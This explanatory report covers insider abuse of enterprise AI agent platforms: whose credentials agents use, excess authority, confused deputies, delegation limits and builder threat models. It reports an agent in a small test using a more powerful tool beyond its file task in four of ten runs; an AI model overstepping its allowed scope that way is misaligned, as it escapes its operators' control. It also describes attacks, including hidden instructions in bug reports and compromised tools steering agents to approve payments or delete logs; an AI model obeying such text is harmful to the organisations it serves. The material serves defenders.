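# Insider abuse of enterprise AI agent platforms

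## How companies build, connect and publish AI agents

An enterprise AI agent platform is software that lets a company's staff set up AI agents that work in the company's own systems. An agent is a language model with instructions, tools and connections that let it carry out tasks in other software, such as reading a sales database, drafting an email or filing a ticket. Setting one up usually requires no programming. The user describes the job in ordinary language, signs the agent in to the systems it needs, and shares it with colleagues. Insider abuse occurs when someone with legitimate access to the platform, or someone who has taken over that person's account, uses an agent to act with authority that nobody else approved.

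These platforms spread quickly in 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for tracking agents. That figure doesn't measure how much people use each agent.

ChatGPT workspace agents are a typical example. OpenAI launched them as a research preview in April 2026. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents them as an evolution of custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that ChatGPT customers could already build. They became generally available on 22 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Workspace agents run on OpenAI's servers, so they can keep working while the people who built them are away. In September OpenAI added "team tasks", a second way for Enterprise customers to share recurring work, and in October it stopped allowing new custom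 GPTs to be created in affected Enterprise workspaces.

### One agent, from creation to daily use

OpenAI's own teams have built several agents, including a Weekly Metrics Reporter. Every Friday it pulls data, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team. A sales analyst who wants a similar agent can follow the procedure in the product's help page, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

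The analyst types a description of the job, or starts from a template. ChatGPT turns the description into a draft plan, the analyst corrects it, and the result opens in an editing screen. At this stage the agent is mostly standing written instructions about which figures matter, how the summary should read and where it should go.

The analyst can then give the agent tools, including web search, reference files, "skills" (reusable instructions for a defined process) and apps such as Google Drive, SharePoint or Slack. More technical builders can attach custom MCP servers, which link the agent to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The available apps depend on what the company's administrators have enabled. Each app also needs a connection, which is a stored sign-in. The analyst chooses whether the connection uses the account of whoever runs the agent or one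 shared account.

Some apps can change things as well as read them. By default, ChatGPT shows a confirmation prompt before the agent sends, edits, posts or deletes anything, but the builder can relax that setting for some or all of these actions. The builder can also add an action constraint to limit how the agent uses an app. For example, the analyst might write that the agent may email only addresses at the company's own domain. ChatGPT generates a rule from that sentence, and the analyst checks it before saving. These rules restrict what the agent may ask an app to do but do not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder forbids email searches for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may still return a message containing it.

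Then the analyst tests the agent by giving it a sample request in preview and reading the output. This is a good test of whether the charts are right, but a weaker test of what the agent could do with requests the analyst did not anticipate. OpenAI's procedure does not call for a second person to check the agent before the analyst selects "Create".

The analyst can keep the new agent private or publish it, which means making it available to people other than its builder. To publish it, the analyst can share a link that anyone in the company can use, list the agent in the company directory, add it to a Slack channel, or invite named colleagues or whole groups. Finally, the analyst schedules the agent to start automatically every Friday morning.

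Colleagues use the agent by typing its name in a ChatGPT conversation or mentioning it in Slack, then asking a question such as why the northern region is down. The analyst can see how many people use the agent and how often it runs, publish an improved version, return to an earlier one, or delete the agent.

The software companies intend people outside engineering to build agents. A customer comment from the software company Rippling, which OpenAI published at launch, describes a sales consultant who built an agent for researching deals and had no help from engineers. For Microsoft's platform, *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) gives the example of a human resources specialist who knows nothing about workflows or agent design and describes an onboarding process in words. Both examples are promotional, so they are better evidence of whom the products are for than of who builds most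 agents. They still matter to a defender because such a specialist is unlikely to have had training in access control.

### Who can change what

A builder is anyone who creates or edits an agent; Microsoft's term is "maker". In ChatGPT, the person who creates an agent owns it and can invite others to edit it or only to chat with it. Administrators set the rules for the whole workspace.

| Role | What the person can normally change | What the person cannot change |
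| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Nothing in the agent; can run it and, with chat access in ChatGPT, read its instructions and list of tools | Its design and its audience |
| Editor | Instructions, files and supported apps; can publish new versions | Who else may edit, the directory listing, the setup of channels such as Slack; cannot delete the agent |
| Owner | Everything an editor can, plus the audience, the editors and the channels; can delete the agent | The workspace's rules on apps, actions and publishing |
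| Administrator | Who may use, build and publish agents; which apps and actions are available; can unpublish or delete agents | Permissions inside a connected system, unless the administrator also manages that system |

The owner decides who gets the agent, but any editor can change what those people get and publish the change without the owner's agreement, so separating the two roles protects less than it appears to. Giving access to groups weakens that protection further. If the owner gives edit rights to a group called "Sales analysts", everyone who later joins that group can edit the agent too, and the person deciding who joins may never have heard of the agent. If someone has access by several routes, OpenAI applies the highest level.

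Microsoft Copilot Studio sets different limits. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* says co-authors can edit, publish and share an agent but cannot delete it. Administrators can limit how makers grant editor and viewer rights. In October 2026, Microsoft announced agent accounts and memory for Copilot Studio. Moore's (2026) *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* describes the aim as agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one person's job. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, available on all paid plans, is closer to a personal assistant that people hand whole tasks to, although colleagues can reuse the skills one person builds. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* explains that administrators can switch off particular actions in a connector for the entire organisation, for instance by letting an app read but not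 write.

### How an agent gets into other systems

When the analyst connects the company's Google Drive, Google asks the analyst to sign in and approve a list of actions that ChatGPT may take there. Google then issues a token, a string of characters that permits those actions for a limited time, without checking who presents it. ChatGPT stores the token and presents it whenever the agent needs a file. ChatGPT never receives the analyst's password. This is delegated access, meaning permission to act in a system on behalf of the person or account that holds the rights there.

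The token can only be used to open files that the account behind it can open. It also permits only what the analyst approved at sign-in, so a read-only token cannot be used to edit a spreadsheet even if the analyst could edit it. Administrators can restrict access further by disabling an app or some of its actions. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), the data an agent can reach in practice depends on all of these limits and on whose account the agent uses.

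None of those limits records why the analyst granted access. Google Drive can check that the token is valid and that the account may open the file, but it generally cannot detect whether the analyst, a colleague or a schedule started the run. Many services also let a platform renew its token without a fresh sign-in, so the connection may keep working long after the analyst has forgotten about it.

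### Three ideas from computer security

Security engineers worked on borrowed authority long before language models existed, and three of their ideas carry over almost unchanged.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), whose design principles engineers still teach. They argued that fewer permissions limit the damage from an accident or mistake and leave fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. The metrics agent needs to read one set of sales figures and post to one channel, so it doesn't need access to the rest of the drive or permission to delete anything. The rule is harder to follow for agents than for ordinary programs, because a builder who describes a job loosely doesn't know in advance which files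 the model will need, and broad access makes the agent work the first time.

Separation of duties means that no one person can both carry out and approve a sensitive act. Saltzer and Schroeder described a closely related principle, "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. Finance departments apply the same principle when one employee enters an invoice and another releases the payment. The protection depends on having two people, so if a single builder's agent has one connection for entering invoices and another for releasing payments, the records may show two accounts even though only one person made a decision.

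A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority at the prompting of someone who has less. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

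Nothing in Hardy's story malfunctioned. The compiler had permission to write to a file for its own bookkeeping, and it also wrote to files that users named, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which purpose a given write served. An agent with a shared connection is in much the same position when a colleague who cannot open the sales database asks it a question about sales. The agent's position is arguably worse, because Hardy's compiler took a file name in one fixed place, whereas an agent takes free text from everyone in its audience and a model interprets the request.

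### Insiders and unreviewed authority

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, deliberately or carelessly, or whose account an outsider has taken over. The sales analyst could be any of these. A malicious analyst who is about to join a competitor has the agent collect customer lists along with the weekly figures. A careless analyst connects a personal account with wide access and shares the link with the whole company. If the analyst's account is compromised, an outsider uses the stolen session to edit the agent without the analyst's involvement.

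On an agent platform, the third form belongs with the other two, although some definitions leave it out because the person behind it is an outsider. All three involve a valid sign-in and features the company deliberately switched on. Limiting what the agent can reach helps against all three, whereas a control that depends on guessing someone's motives will miss at least two of them.

Unreviewed authority is power to act that nobody other than its holder has approved for the use in question. In the analyst's case, a manager agreed that the analyst should see the sales database, an administrator enabled the database app in ChatGPT, and another administrator gave the sales department permission to build agents. Each decision may have been sensible, but no one except the analyst decided that a program should read the database each Friday and answer questions about it from two hundred people in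 a Slack channel. The analyst set this up alone, without breaking into anything or bypassing a control.

An agent can therefore have unreviewed authority without anyone having done wrong, and the metrics agent is very probably harmless. Lack of review is also a separate problem from excessive permissions, since an agent with narrow permissions can go unreviewed and a committee can approve one with far too many. Customers largely decide whether anyone reviews their agents. OpenAI advises administrators to decide what they expect for review, approval, rollback and incident response before broadly rolling out agents that can write to external systems.

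## Whose permissions an agent uses

When an agent opens a file or approves a payment, the connected system checks the permissions of an account. That account may belong to the person running the agent, the person who built it, or neither. The builder usually chooses the account in a single setting when adding a tool, and that choice largely determines what everyone else can do through the agent.

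### Three arrangements

When an agent uses the user's own account, each person signs in to the connected system and the agent acts with that person's rights. With builder credentials, the agent uses the builder's account for everyone who runs it. With an agent-owned account, it uses a shared account or a service account (an account for a program rather than a person), no matter who runs it.

Let P(x) be everything that account x may do, and let S be everything that the agent's tools expose. An agent using account x can do only what is in both sets, written P(x) ∩ S.

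- With the user's own account, the agent can do P(user) ∩ S.
- With builder credentials, every user gets P(builder) ∩ S.
- With an agent-owned account, every user gets P(agent's account) ∩ S.

Excess authority is whatever a person can do through an agent but could not do with their own account. When the agent runs with the builder's credentials, excess authority is the part of P(builder) ∩ S that lies outside P(user). An agent that runs with the user's own credentials gives them no excess authority, because P(user) ∩ S lies entirely within P(user).

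How much excess authority an agent gives a user depends on the access that user already has. The same agent may give a colleague in finance almost nothing new and a recent recruit a great deal. An agent-owned account can give even the builder excess authority if it has rights the builder lacks.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a finance analyst who can read 12,000 invoices and approve payments builds an agent that answers questions about invoices. The analyst shares it with 400 staff, who can each see about 30 invoices and cannot approve payments. The agent's tools can look up any invoice and approve payments. If the agent runs under its own service account, that account can read the 2,000 unpaid invoices and do nothing else.

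| Account the agent uses | What each of the 400 staff can do through the agent | Excess authority per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own | Read about 30 invoices | None |
| The builder's | Read 12,000 invoices and approve payments | About 11,970 invoices, plus approving payments |
| Agent-owned | Read 2,000 unpaid invoices | Roughly 1,970 to 2,000 invoices, depending on how many of the person's own are unpaid |

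If we count each invoice once for every person who can read it, the total is 12,000 under the staff's own accounts and 4.8 million under builder credentials. The more serious problem is that 400 people who could not approve a payment now can, and each approval reaches the finance system under the analyst's account. A confirmation prompt does little to help if the person who wants the money sent is the one answering it.

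The analyst could remove the approval tool, which would shrink S and stop anyone from approving payments through the agent, whichever account it uses. Builder credentials would still expose the 11,970 invoices. Switching to the service account would also block access to most of those invoices, but staff could then no longer look up their own paid invoices. Only running the agent under each user's own account would remove all excess authority, but a clerk couldn't then use it to find the total the company owes a supplier.

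The builder's permissions, P(builder), can also grow after someone has reviewed the agent. If a promotion lets the analyst read another 5,000 invoices, all 400 staff can read them through the agent too, even though nobody has edited the agent.

An instruction from the analyst telling the agent to show people only their own invoices would not be enough either. The model would probably comply most of the time, but the instruction changes neither P nor S, and the finance system would still release any invoice that the analyst's account can open. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an approval rule in a prompt is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces, because a model can ignore the prompt.

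It can be hard to tell from the portal what an agent can access. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes three demonstration agents for sales, finance and inventory. Microsoft's portal listed the same single connection under each, which made their access look identical. The exported definitions gave each agent a different list of permitted tools, so the sales agent could not use the credit tools. The agents had less access than the portal suggested, but a reviewer who checked only the portal could not have distinguished them from agents with broader access.

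Giving an agent a tool it doesn't need for the job is a risk even when nobody means harm. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent a task that required only reading and writing files, along with a tool that could run any command. In four of ten runs, the agent went beyond the task and used the more powerful tool. The test was small and used GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, but leaving out an unnecessary tool takes little effort.

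### Why builders lend out their accounts

Builder credentials let everyone else use an agent without signing in, and sometimes they are the only way colleagues can get an answer. Duffy (2026) described such a case on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, a system for managing service requests, and wanted colleagues to get answers from it through an agent in Teams or Copilot. Duffy's first attempts failed, but the agent worked after Duffy selected an option that a coworker had pointed out, called "maker-provided credentials".

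That agent was built to provide excess authority, which may have been entirely reasonable. For tool sign-ins, Microsoft recommends builder credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number or a weather forecast, and the user's own account where only certain people should see the data. Whether Duffy's choice fits that advice depends on what the ServiceNow records contain. Even with read-only access, colleagues could read records they shouldn't see.

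### What the platforms offer

ChatGPT workspace agents have two options for each app, "end-user account" and "agent-owned account". OpenAI uses the second label for a shared connection through either a service account or the builder's personal account, and using the personal account amounts to builder credentials. OpenAI recommends a service account where possible and warns that a personal one may let anyone who can use the agent read data or take actions as its creator.

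In Slack, an agent cannot use each user's own account, because OpenAI requires a shared connection for every app the agent uses there. A builder adding an existing agent to a Slack channel may therefore have to switch its connections first. This can give everyone in the channel excess authority, even if the agent gave nobody excess authority in ChatGPT, and the builder may think they are only adding a new place to chat.

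ChatGPT administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with agent-owned connections. That permission covers both personal and service accounts, so administrators cannot use it to allow only service accounts.

Copilot Studio lets builders choose between end-user and maker-provided credentials. Gomez lists two more options: a service principal, which is an application's own account, for connectors that support one, and a connection shared across an environment. An environment is a container for a group of agents and the rules that apply to them. Microsoft's agent accounts, announced in October and still in preview, are another option and give an agent its own mailbox and presence in Teams, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

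Glean, a workplace search and agent platform, is stricter. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* guarantees that the platform bases access on the person running the agent, regardless of who created or published it. For shared workflows, Glean has a separate category of "independent agents" with their own identities. Glean also advises builders to prefer its own tools to custom ones that use API keys. Such a key usually gives the same access no matter who triggers the tool, so checking the user's identity may not limit what a custom tool can do.

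| Platform | User's own account | Builder credentials | Agent-owned account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Yes, except in Slack | Yes, if the shared connection uses the builder's personal account | Yes, with a service account |
| Copilot Studio | Yes, in supported channels | Yes, unless an administrator blocks them | Yes, through service principals, environment-level connections or agent accounts (in preview) |
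| Glean | Yes, for scheduled agents that individual users activate | No; the rights of the person running the agent apply | Yes, for independent agents |

Microsoft has given two answers about whose credentials a new Copilot Studio tool uses by default. In a post on ten common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft wrote that builders may end up with builder credentials because they are "the default setting of certain tools". In the same passage, it wrote that tools use end-user credentials by default and that a builder who switches gets a warning. Both can be true if end-user credentials are the general rule and certain tools are exceptions, but Microsoft does not name the exceptions there. Duffy's agent worked only after a deliberate change, which fits the general rule.

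Microsoft's documentation for administrators says that builders can choose either kind of credentials by default. So most new tools probably start with the user's own account, but builders can select their own credentials from a menu. A defender who wants to know whose credentials an agent uses has to check each of its tools.

### Blocking builder credentials

Administrators can remove builder credentials from that menu. Microsoft (2026) dates the preview of this control to September 2025, and a Microsoft notice republished by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability. The control is off by default. Administrators can apply it to one environment or a group, but they cannot exempt a single environment within a group.

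The block takes effect almost immediately, on existing agents as well as new ones. Every tool in the environment then requires the user's own sign-in, including automated workflows that agents use as tools. Microsoft states that the block also applies to other stored credentials, such as API keys. In the invoice example, each of the 400 staff would be limited to about 30 invoices again.

Requiring users to sign in also stops some useful work. An agent that runs on a schedule or starts when an email arrives fails because nobody is present to sign in. If the invoice agent sent a list of overdue bills every morning, the list would stop coming. Duffy's agent would no longer answer colleagues who lack their own access to ServiceNow. Microsoft also says that tools don't support user sign-in in some places, including mobile apps and Azure Bot Service channels, so agents there would presumably lose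 any tool that requires it.

Microsoft suggests using the block in production environments where staff share agents that reach internal systems, and combining it with limits on sharing. The block applies to whole environments, so a company could keep its scheduled agents in a separate environment where builder credentials remain available. This would at least put the riskier agents in one place, where staff can review them.

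### Access that belongs to someone other than the builder

Blocking builder credentials protects the builder's data from users, but does less to protect users from the builder. Suppose the finance director runs the invoice agent under their own account. The director gains no extra authority, but the agent now uses the director's rights to follow instructions the analyst wrote. The director agreed to the connection, probably without reading those instructions. If the director had already signed in to the finance system, Copilot Studio may reuse that session without asking again. Users can later revoke the permission on the agent's connections page, if they remember it exists.

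Similarly, when colleagues can edit an agent, it may use its owner's access to follow an editor's instructions. OpenAI notes that some of a ChatGPT agent's connected accounts remain tied to the owner even when others edit it. OpenAI limits this in Slack, where only the owner can add or update the agent's apps while the agent is active in a channel.

A service account gets its rights from whoever set it up, who may never have seen the agent. Microsoft's newer system can apply one such decision to many agents. In Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts and sign-ins, a company can create identities for its agents from a template called an "agent identity blueprint". The blueprint contains the credentials, and every agent identity made from it inherits any permission granted to the blueprint.

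On 4 November 2026, Microsoft began letting ordinary users create these blueprints by default, according to Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026). Previously, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create them. Administrators can turn the new right off, but blueprints that users have already made will remain. Users who can create a blueprint can't necessarily grant it permissions, which limits the risk. But whoever later grants a permission needs to know how many agents will receive it.

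An agent's identity also does not reveal whose rights it uses. Copilot Studio now creates an Entra identity for every new agent, though KBY Technologies found that Microsoft gives two start dates for that policy, May and July 2026. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* tells administrators to distinguish between an agent's identity, an agent acting on behalf of a user, and an agent with its own user account. The differences affect which rules apply. KBY Technologies points out that an access policy aimed at users does not cover agents' user accounts, which need a separate policy.

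### Agents that call other agents

An agent can also gain access by passing part of its task to another agent. Suppose agent A uses the user's own account and calls agent B, which uses its builder's. The user can reach P(user) ∩ S through A and may also reach P(builder of B) ∩ S through B, where S is now the set of things that B's tools expose. Each extra agent can add to what the user can reach, but a reviewer who examined only A would find no excess authority.

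Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that one Copilot Studio agent could act with another agent's access. The publisher sells agent security.

Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* requires the builder of the calling agent to own the other agent or to have had it shared with them. Both agents must be in the same environment. Newer documentation that Gomez quotes adds that sharing a parent agent doesn't share the agents connected to it, so the owner must share each of those separately with its intended users. It isn't clear whether Microsoft introduced any of these rules because of Zenity's work. Agents still accept connections from others in their environment by default, although an agent's builder can turn this off.

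The rules control who may connect to an agent, but they don't compare the two agents' permissions. In Microsoft's example, a parent agent isn't allowed to delete records, but a connected agent is. Microsoft advises builders not to have the parent call the connected agent where a record could be deleted without proper approval. Gomez notes that the platform doesn't block such calls, and describes the result as a confused deputy. Copilot Studio can also pass the conversation history to the connected agent unless the builder clears that option.

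Gomez notes that Copilot Studio can run agents on more than one "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. Microsoft wrote the newer sharing rules for one harness and the advice about more powerful connected agents for another. Administrators therefore need to know which harness their agents use before relying on either document.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical case of borrowed access in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In the scenario, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

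Over time, other agents come to rely on a procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and can use the agent's permissions. With carefully worded requests, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

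The attacker in this story comes in through a tool, but an employee who could send the agent requests would benefit from the same broad permissions. In a second scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the organisation gave it write access across the file system. Deleting the logs is a clear case of excess authority, because the agent's account had a permission that P(user) did not include.

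### Authority that can only shrink

Goel considers an enterprise agent with the same weakness. Its company-wide credentials let developers retrieve source code that they cannot open themselves. Goel proposes an on-behalf-of token, which lets the agent act for a particular user without exceeding that user's rights. In the formula, this replaces the agent's account with P(user), and it also preserves a record of who made each request. The drawbacks are that the tokens require extra systems to manage them, narrow permissions can make workflows awkward, and the agent has less freedom to work alone.

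Recent research tries to extend that limit to long chains of agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that an agent should have its own identity instead of impersonating a user, and should act only while a user has delegated authority to it. The paper's system checks every action against the agent's identity and its delegated authority. The delegation can carry conditions, so an employee might, for instance, let an email agent read a mailbox only from inside the company network.

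Ibrahim and Li think that ordinary sign-in tokens handle delegation badly, because their contents stay fixed after issue and a chain of agents needs tokens nested inside one another. They propose adding delegation rules on top of a company's existing permissions, so the company would not have to rewrite rules such as who may open which invoice. Each delegation along a chain would have to be narrower than the one before.

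Muruaga works out what "narrower" means mathematically. Every person or agent in the chain has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). When authority passes from one scope to another, software outside the model computes the new scope:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

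The symbol ∪ denotes the union of two sets. A permission applies only if both scopes contain it, while a prohibition applies if either scope contains it. Suppose one of the 400 staff starts the invoice agent. The employee's scope covers 30 invoices and no approvals, while the agent's role covers 12,000 invoices and includes approvals. The overlap is 30 invoices and no approvals, and the invoice agent cannot regain the ability to approve by calling a payments agent.

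Muruaga also limits how much damage a chain can do by giving it a budget. Each agent inherits a record of what earlier agents have used, so passing on a task cannot reset the budget. Under that condition, Muruaga proves by induction that each agent can affect only a subset of the resources its predecessor could affect. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain therefore has only the authority left at that point.

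The list of forbidden combinations covers a risk that P(x) ∩ S does not. An employee may be allowed both to read confidential documents and to email people outside the company, but an agent that does both can leak the documents. Muruaga's system tracks the actions in a session and blocks the second action if the pair is on the list.

To test it, Muruaga inserted attack actions directly into agents' work, so that the results would not depend on whether a model could be tricked. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four areas tested. Checking actions against the declared purpose of the task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' usefulness also fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

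The guarantee about combinations requires a complete list of forbidden combinations and covers only a single session. An agent could escape the check by reading a document in one session and emailing it in another. Muruaga also assumes that nobody compromises the identity and policy systems, which excludes attacks by a rogue administrator. Delegation can only reduce authority, but the person who starts the chain can still misuse the authority they have. If a payments manager asks the agent to approve a false invoice, the manager's right to approve payments passes down the chain intact.

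## How an insider gains authority nobody reviewed

A payments manager who has an agent approve a false invoice is misusing a right that the company deliberately granted. An employee who builds agents can put together authority that the company never decided to give anyone. Security teams plan for such cases with a threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, what they can already do and what they could gain. In this case, the builder has an ordinary staff account, permission to create agents and whatever access the job requires. They can gain the extra authority by editing an agent, without finding a flaw in any software.

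### Four changes to an agent

An agent becomes more dangerous when it gains stronger access, reaches more people, stops asking for confirmation or starts running unattended. Each change removes a check that someone else would ordinarily have made.

| Change | Ordinary safeguard it weakens | Who would normally have noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger access | The access request, which someone has to approve | The owner of the data or system, or the builder's manager |
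| More people | The rule that staff see only what their jobs require | Whoever decides who may see the data |
| No confirmation | A look at each action before it happens | The person running the agent |
| Unattended runs | The presence of a person during the work | The person who would have started the run, and colleagues nearby |

Employees who need access to a new system normally ask a manager or the system's owner, who can refuse. The request also leaves a record that an auditor can find later. Adding a tool to an agent may involve no request, because the builder connects an account that already has access. The finance analyst with the invoice agent could add payment approval this way, since the analyst may already have permission to approve payments. The finance system's owner would see only a familiar account performing its usual actions.

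Some tools also give an agent more access than their names suggest. Microsoft warns that a general-purpose tool for sending web requests directly to other services can bypass the checks built into approved connectors. A reviewer who looked only at the list of connectors would miss this tool. Administrators can confine such tools to development environments, where builders test agents before sharing them.

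Later access reviews may catch access that nobody approved at the start, but they are slow even for ordinary accounts. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions found in suppliers' cloud systems. Verizon considers it nearly impossible to make informed least-privilege decisions in those environments in the time businesses usually have.

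When a builder shares an agent with more people, they can use its access without asking anyone for it. A clerk who wanted to read 12,000 invoices would once have had to persuade someone in finance, and the request might have seemed odd. Microsoft points out that people who don't know what a widely shared agent is for may set off sensitive actions by accident, and that an attacker with minimal access can use the agent as a way in. Administrators can cap the number of people who receive an agent, which stops a careless builder from sharing it with the whole company, but a malicious builder may need to share it with only one accomplice.

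The person running an agent answers its confirmation prompts. If that person is also the builder, nobody else reviews the action, so removing the prompts does little to weaken the company's protection against a malicious builder. Removing them matters more when colleagues run the agent, because a colleague who had only asked about an invoice might question a prompt to approve a payment.

Even an attentive colleague may not see enough to object. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, IBM, 2026) describes a test of an assistant that read bug reports and proposed fixes once a developer had tagged a report. The assistant's development team regarded the tag as consent to anything the assistant then did. The testers showed that a report could contain instructions that the assistant would process but the developer's screen would not display,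 so the developer could approve a report without seeing everything the assistant received.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a prompt or to spot errors a person would notice without trying, such as a report with the wrong customers in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. Having a person start each run at least limits how often a mistake can repeat.

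Each of these changes may look trivial on its own. Few managers would object if the analyst used an agent to approve payments while watching it, or if 400 colleagues used one to look up their invoices. But if the same agent does both under the analyst's account, all 400 colleagues can pay suppliers.

### The careless builder

Microsoft illustrates carelessness with a help-desk agent. Someone on a support team gives an agent simple instructions and connects it to a company database to look up customer information and give better answers. The builder then decides alone that users don't need to authenticate (sign in), reasoning that the agent is only for internal use and that the data belongs to employees anyway. No alert goes off, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

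The builder made two of the four changes. The agent gained access to the database. It also reached more people than the builder realised, because an agent without authentication cannot distinguish a colleague from anyone else who has the link. The reasoning was also poor, since the tables held customer information. Microsoft counts more than half of its ten common mistakes in this agent.

Copilot Studio requires sign-in by default and warns builders who turn it off, first while they design the agent and again when they publish it. The help-desk builder would presumably have dismissed both warnings because they had already decided the agent was harmless. An administrator's policy against unauthenticated agents would have worked regardless of what the builder believed.

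Microsoft writes that such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates one. The post gives no count and promotes Microsoft's own detection tools, one of which finds the help-desk agent by searching for agents without authentication. Still, the story is believable because a helpful employee might take every step in it on a busy day.

### The malicious builder

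In the Australian guidance's example of a patching agent, the malicious insider is a user who asks the agent to delete the firewall logs as well as install a patch. The insider depends on the broad access that someone else gave the agent. The insider also has to put the harmful request into words, which a filter or a suspicious colleague could find.

If the insider had built the agent, they could have put the harmful request in its standing instructions. Colleagues who asked for an ordinary patch would have set off the deletion without knowing it, and a check on what users type would have found nothing unusual. The insider would also have chosen which tools the agent had and whether it asked before deleting anything. A colleague might even have trusted the agent more because it came from someone in IT.

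A builder still can't give an agent rights that no available account has. If no account the insider can connect has permission to delete firewall logs, the insider can't build an agent that deletes them. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. That would stop the insider in either role, provided it covered every account the builder could connect, including the builder's own.

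Other advice in the guidance depends more on who builds the agents. The agencies recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads data and another that acts on it. They also suggest that several agents should agree before a moderately risky action, and that a person should also approve when the stakes are high. These measures may catch a model's mistake or contain an agent that an outsider has compromised. But if one insider wrote the instructions for every agent, the agents' agreement is not an independent check. Duties therefore have to be separated among the people who control the agents as well as among the agents.

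### The stolen account

An outsider who takes over a builder's account also gets the builder's agents and their connections. The outsider may not need a password for the finance system, because an agent already has a sign-in there. The outsider may not know how the company pays its suppliers, but an agent built to answer questions about invoices can help the outsider find out.

Stronger sign-in checks, such as a code from a separate device, help against outsiders but do not stop careless or malicious builders, who sign in as themselves. The genuine builder may also notice an edit they didn't make, especially in an agent they use every week. After locking the outsider out, the company still has to check the agents for edits, since changing a password does not undo them.

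Some insiders are hard to categorize. Verizon describes North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs, and very roughly estimates their number in the low thousands. Although the identity is stolen, the employer issued the account to the person using it, so a second sign-in check would let that person in.

| Control | Careless builder | Malicious builder | Stolen account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
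| Training and warnings | Help a builder who has doubts | Little effect | Little effect |
| Stronger sign-in checks | No effect | No effect | Often keep the outsider out |
| Confirmation prompts that the builder answers | Catch some unexpected actions | No effect | No effect if the outsider answers them |
| Limits on access and sharing that builders cannot change | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
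| Approval by a second person | Catches mistakes the builder missed | Works if the reviewer is independent and understands the agent | Works if the outsider cannot also approve |

It makes sense to start with limits that apply to everyone and have reviewers focus on agents that need to exceed them. Training is worthwhile because careless builders are probably the most common kind, but it is a poor reason to give every builder access to payment approval.

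### Why threat models leave out the malicious builder

Most of this advice assumes that builders mean well. Microsoft attributes the mistakes it sees to small, "well-intentioned" choices. The Australian guidance lists misconfiguration, overly broad permissions and unintentionally inherited roles as reasons an agent may have too much access. A builder who deliberately gives an agent too much access is a different problem, even if the resulting settings look the same.

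In their second test, Eykholt and colleagues examined a platform on which users could assemble agents from ready-made tools and publish them. They assumed the attacker was a user with permission to build agents. They noted that such a user could "trivially" deploy a deliberately malicious agent, but put this out of scope because it would not reveal a vulnerability in the platform.

They looked instead for ways a builder could reach the platform's own servers, and found several weaknesses. Builders could run unrestricted code in the hosting environment, which contained sensitive material such as certificates and details of internal services. Some data also persisted between sessions, so one user might be able to read another's data. The vendor can fix these faults for every customer at once.

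A malicious agent is harder for a vendor to treat as a fault. If an agent emails a customer list to an outside address, the email tool has worked as designed, and the vendor cannot easily know whether the address belongs to a business partner or to the builder's next employer. If testers counted every harmful use as a vulnerability, they could never finish the report, and the vendor could fix very little of what it listed. It is therefore sensible to leave malicious agents out of scope so that a penetration test stays focused on the platform.

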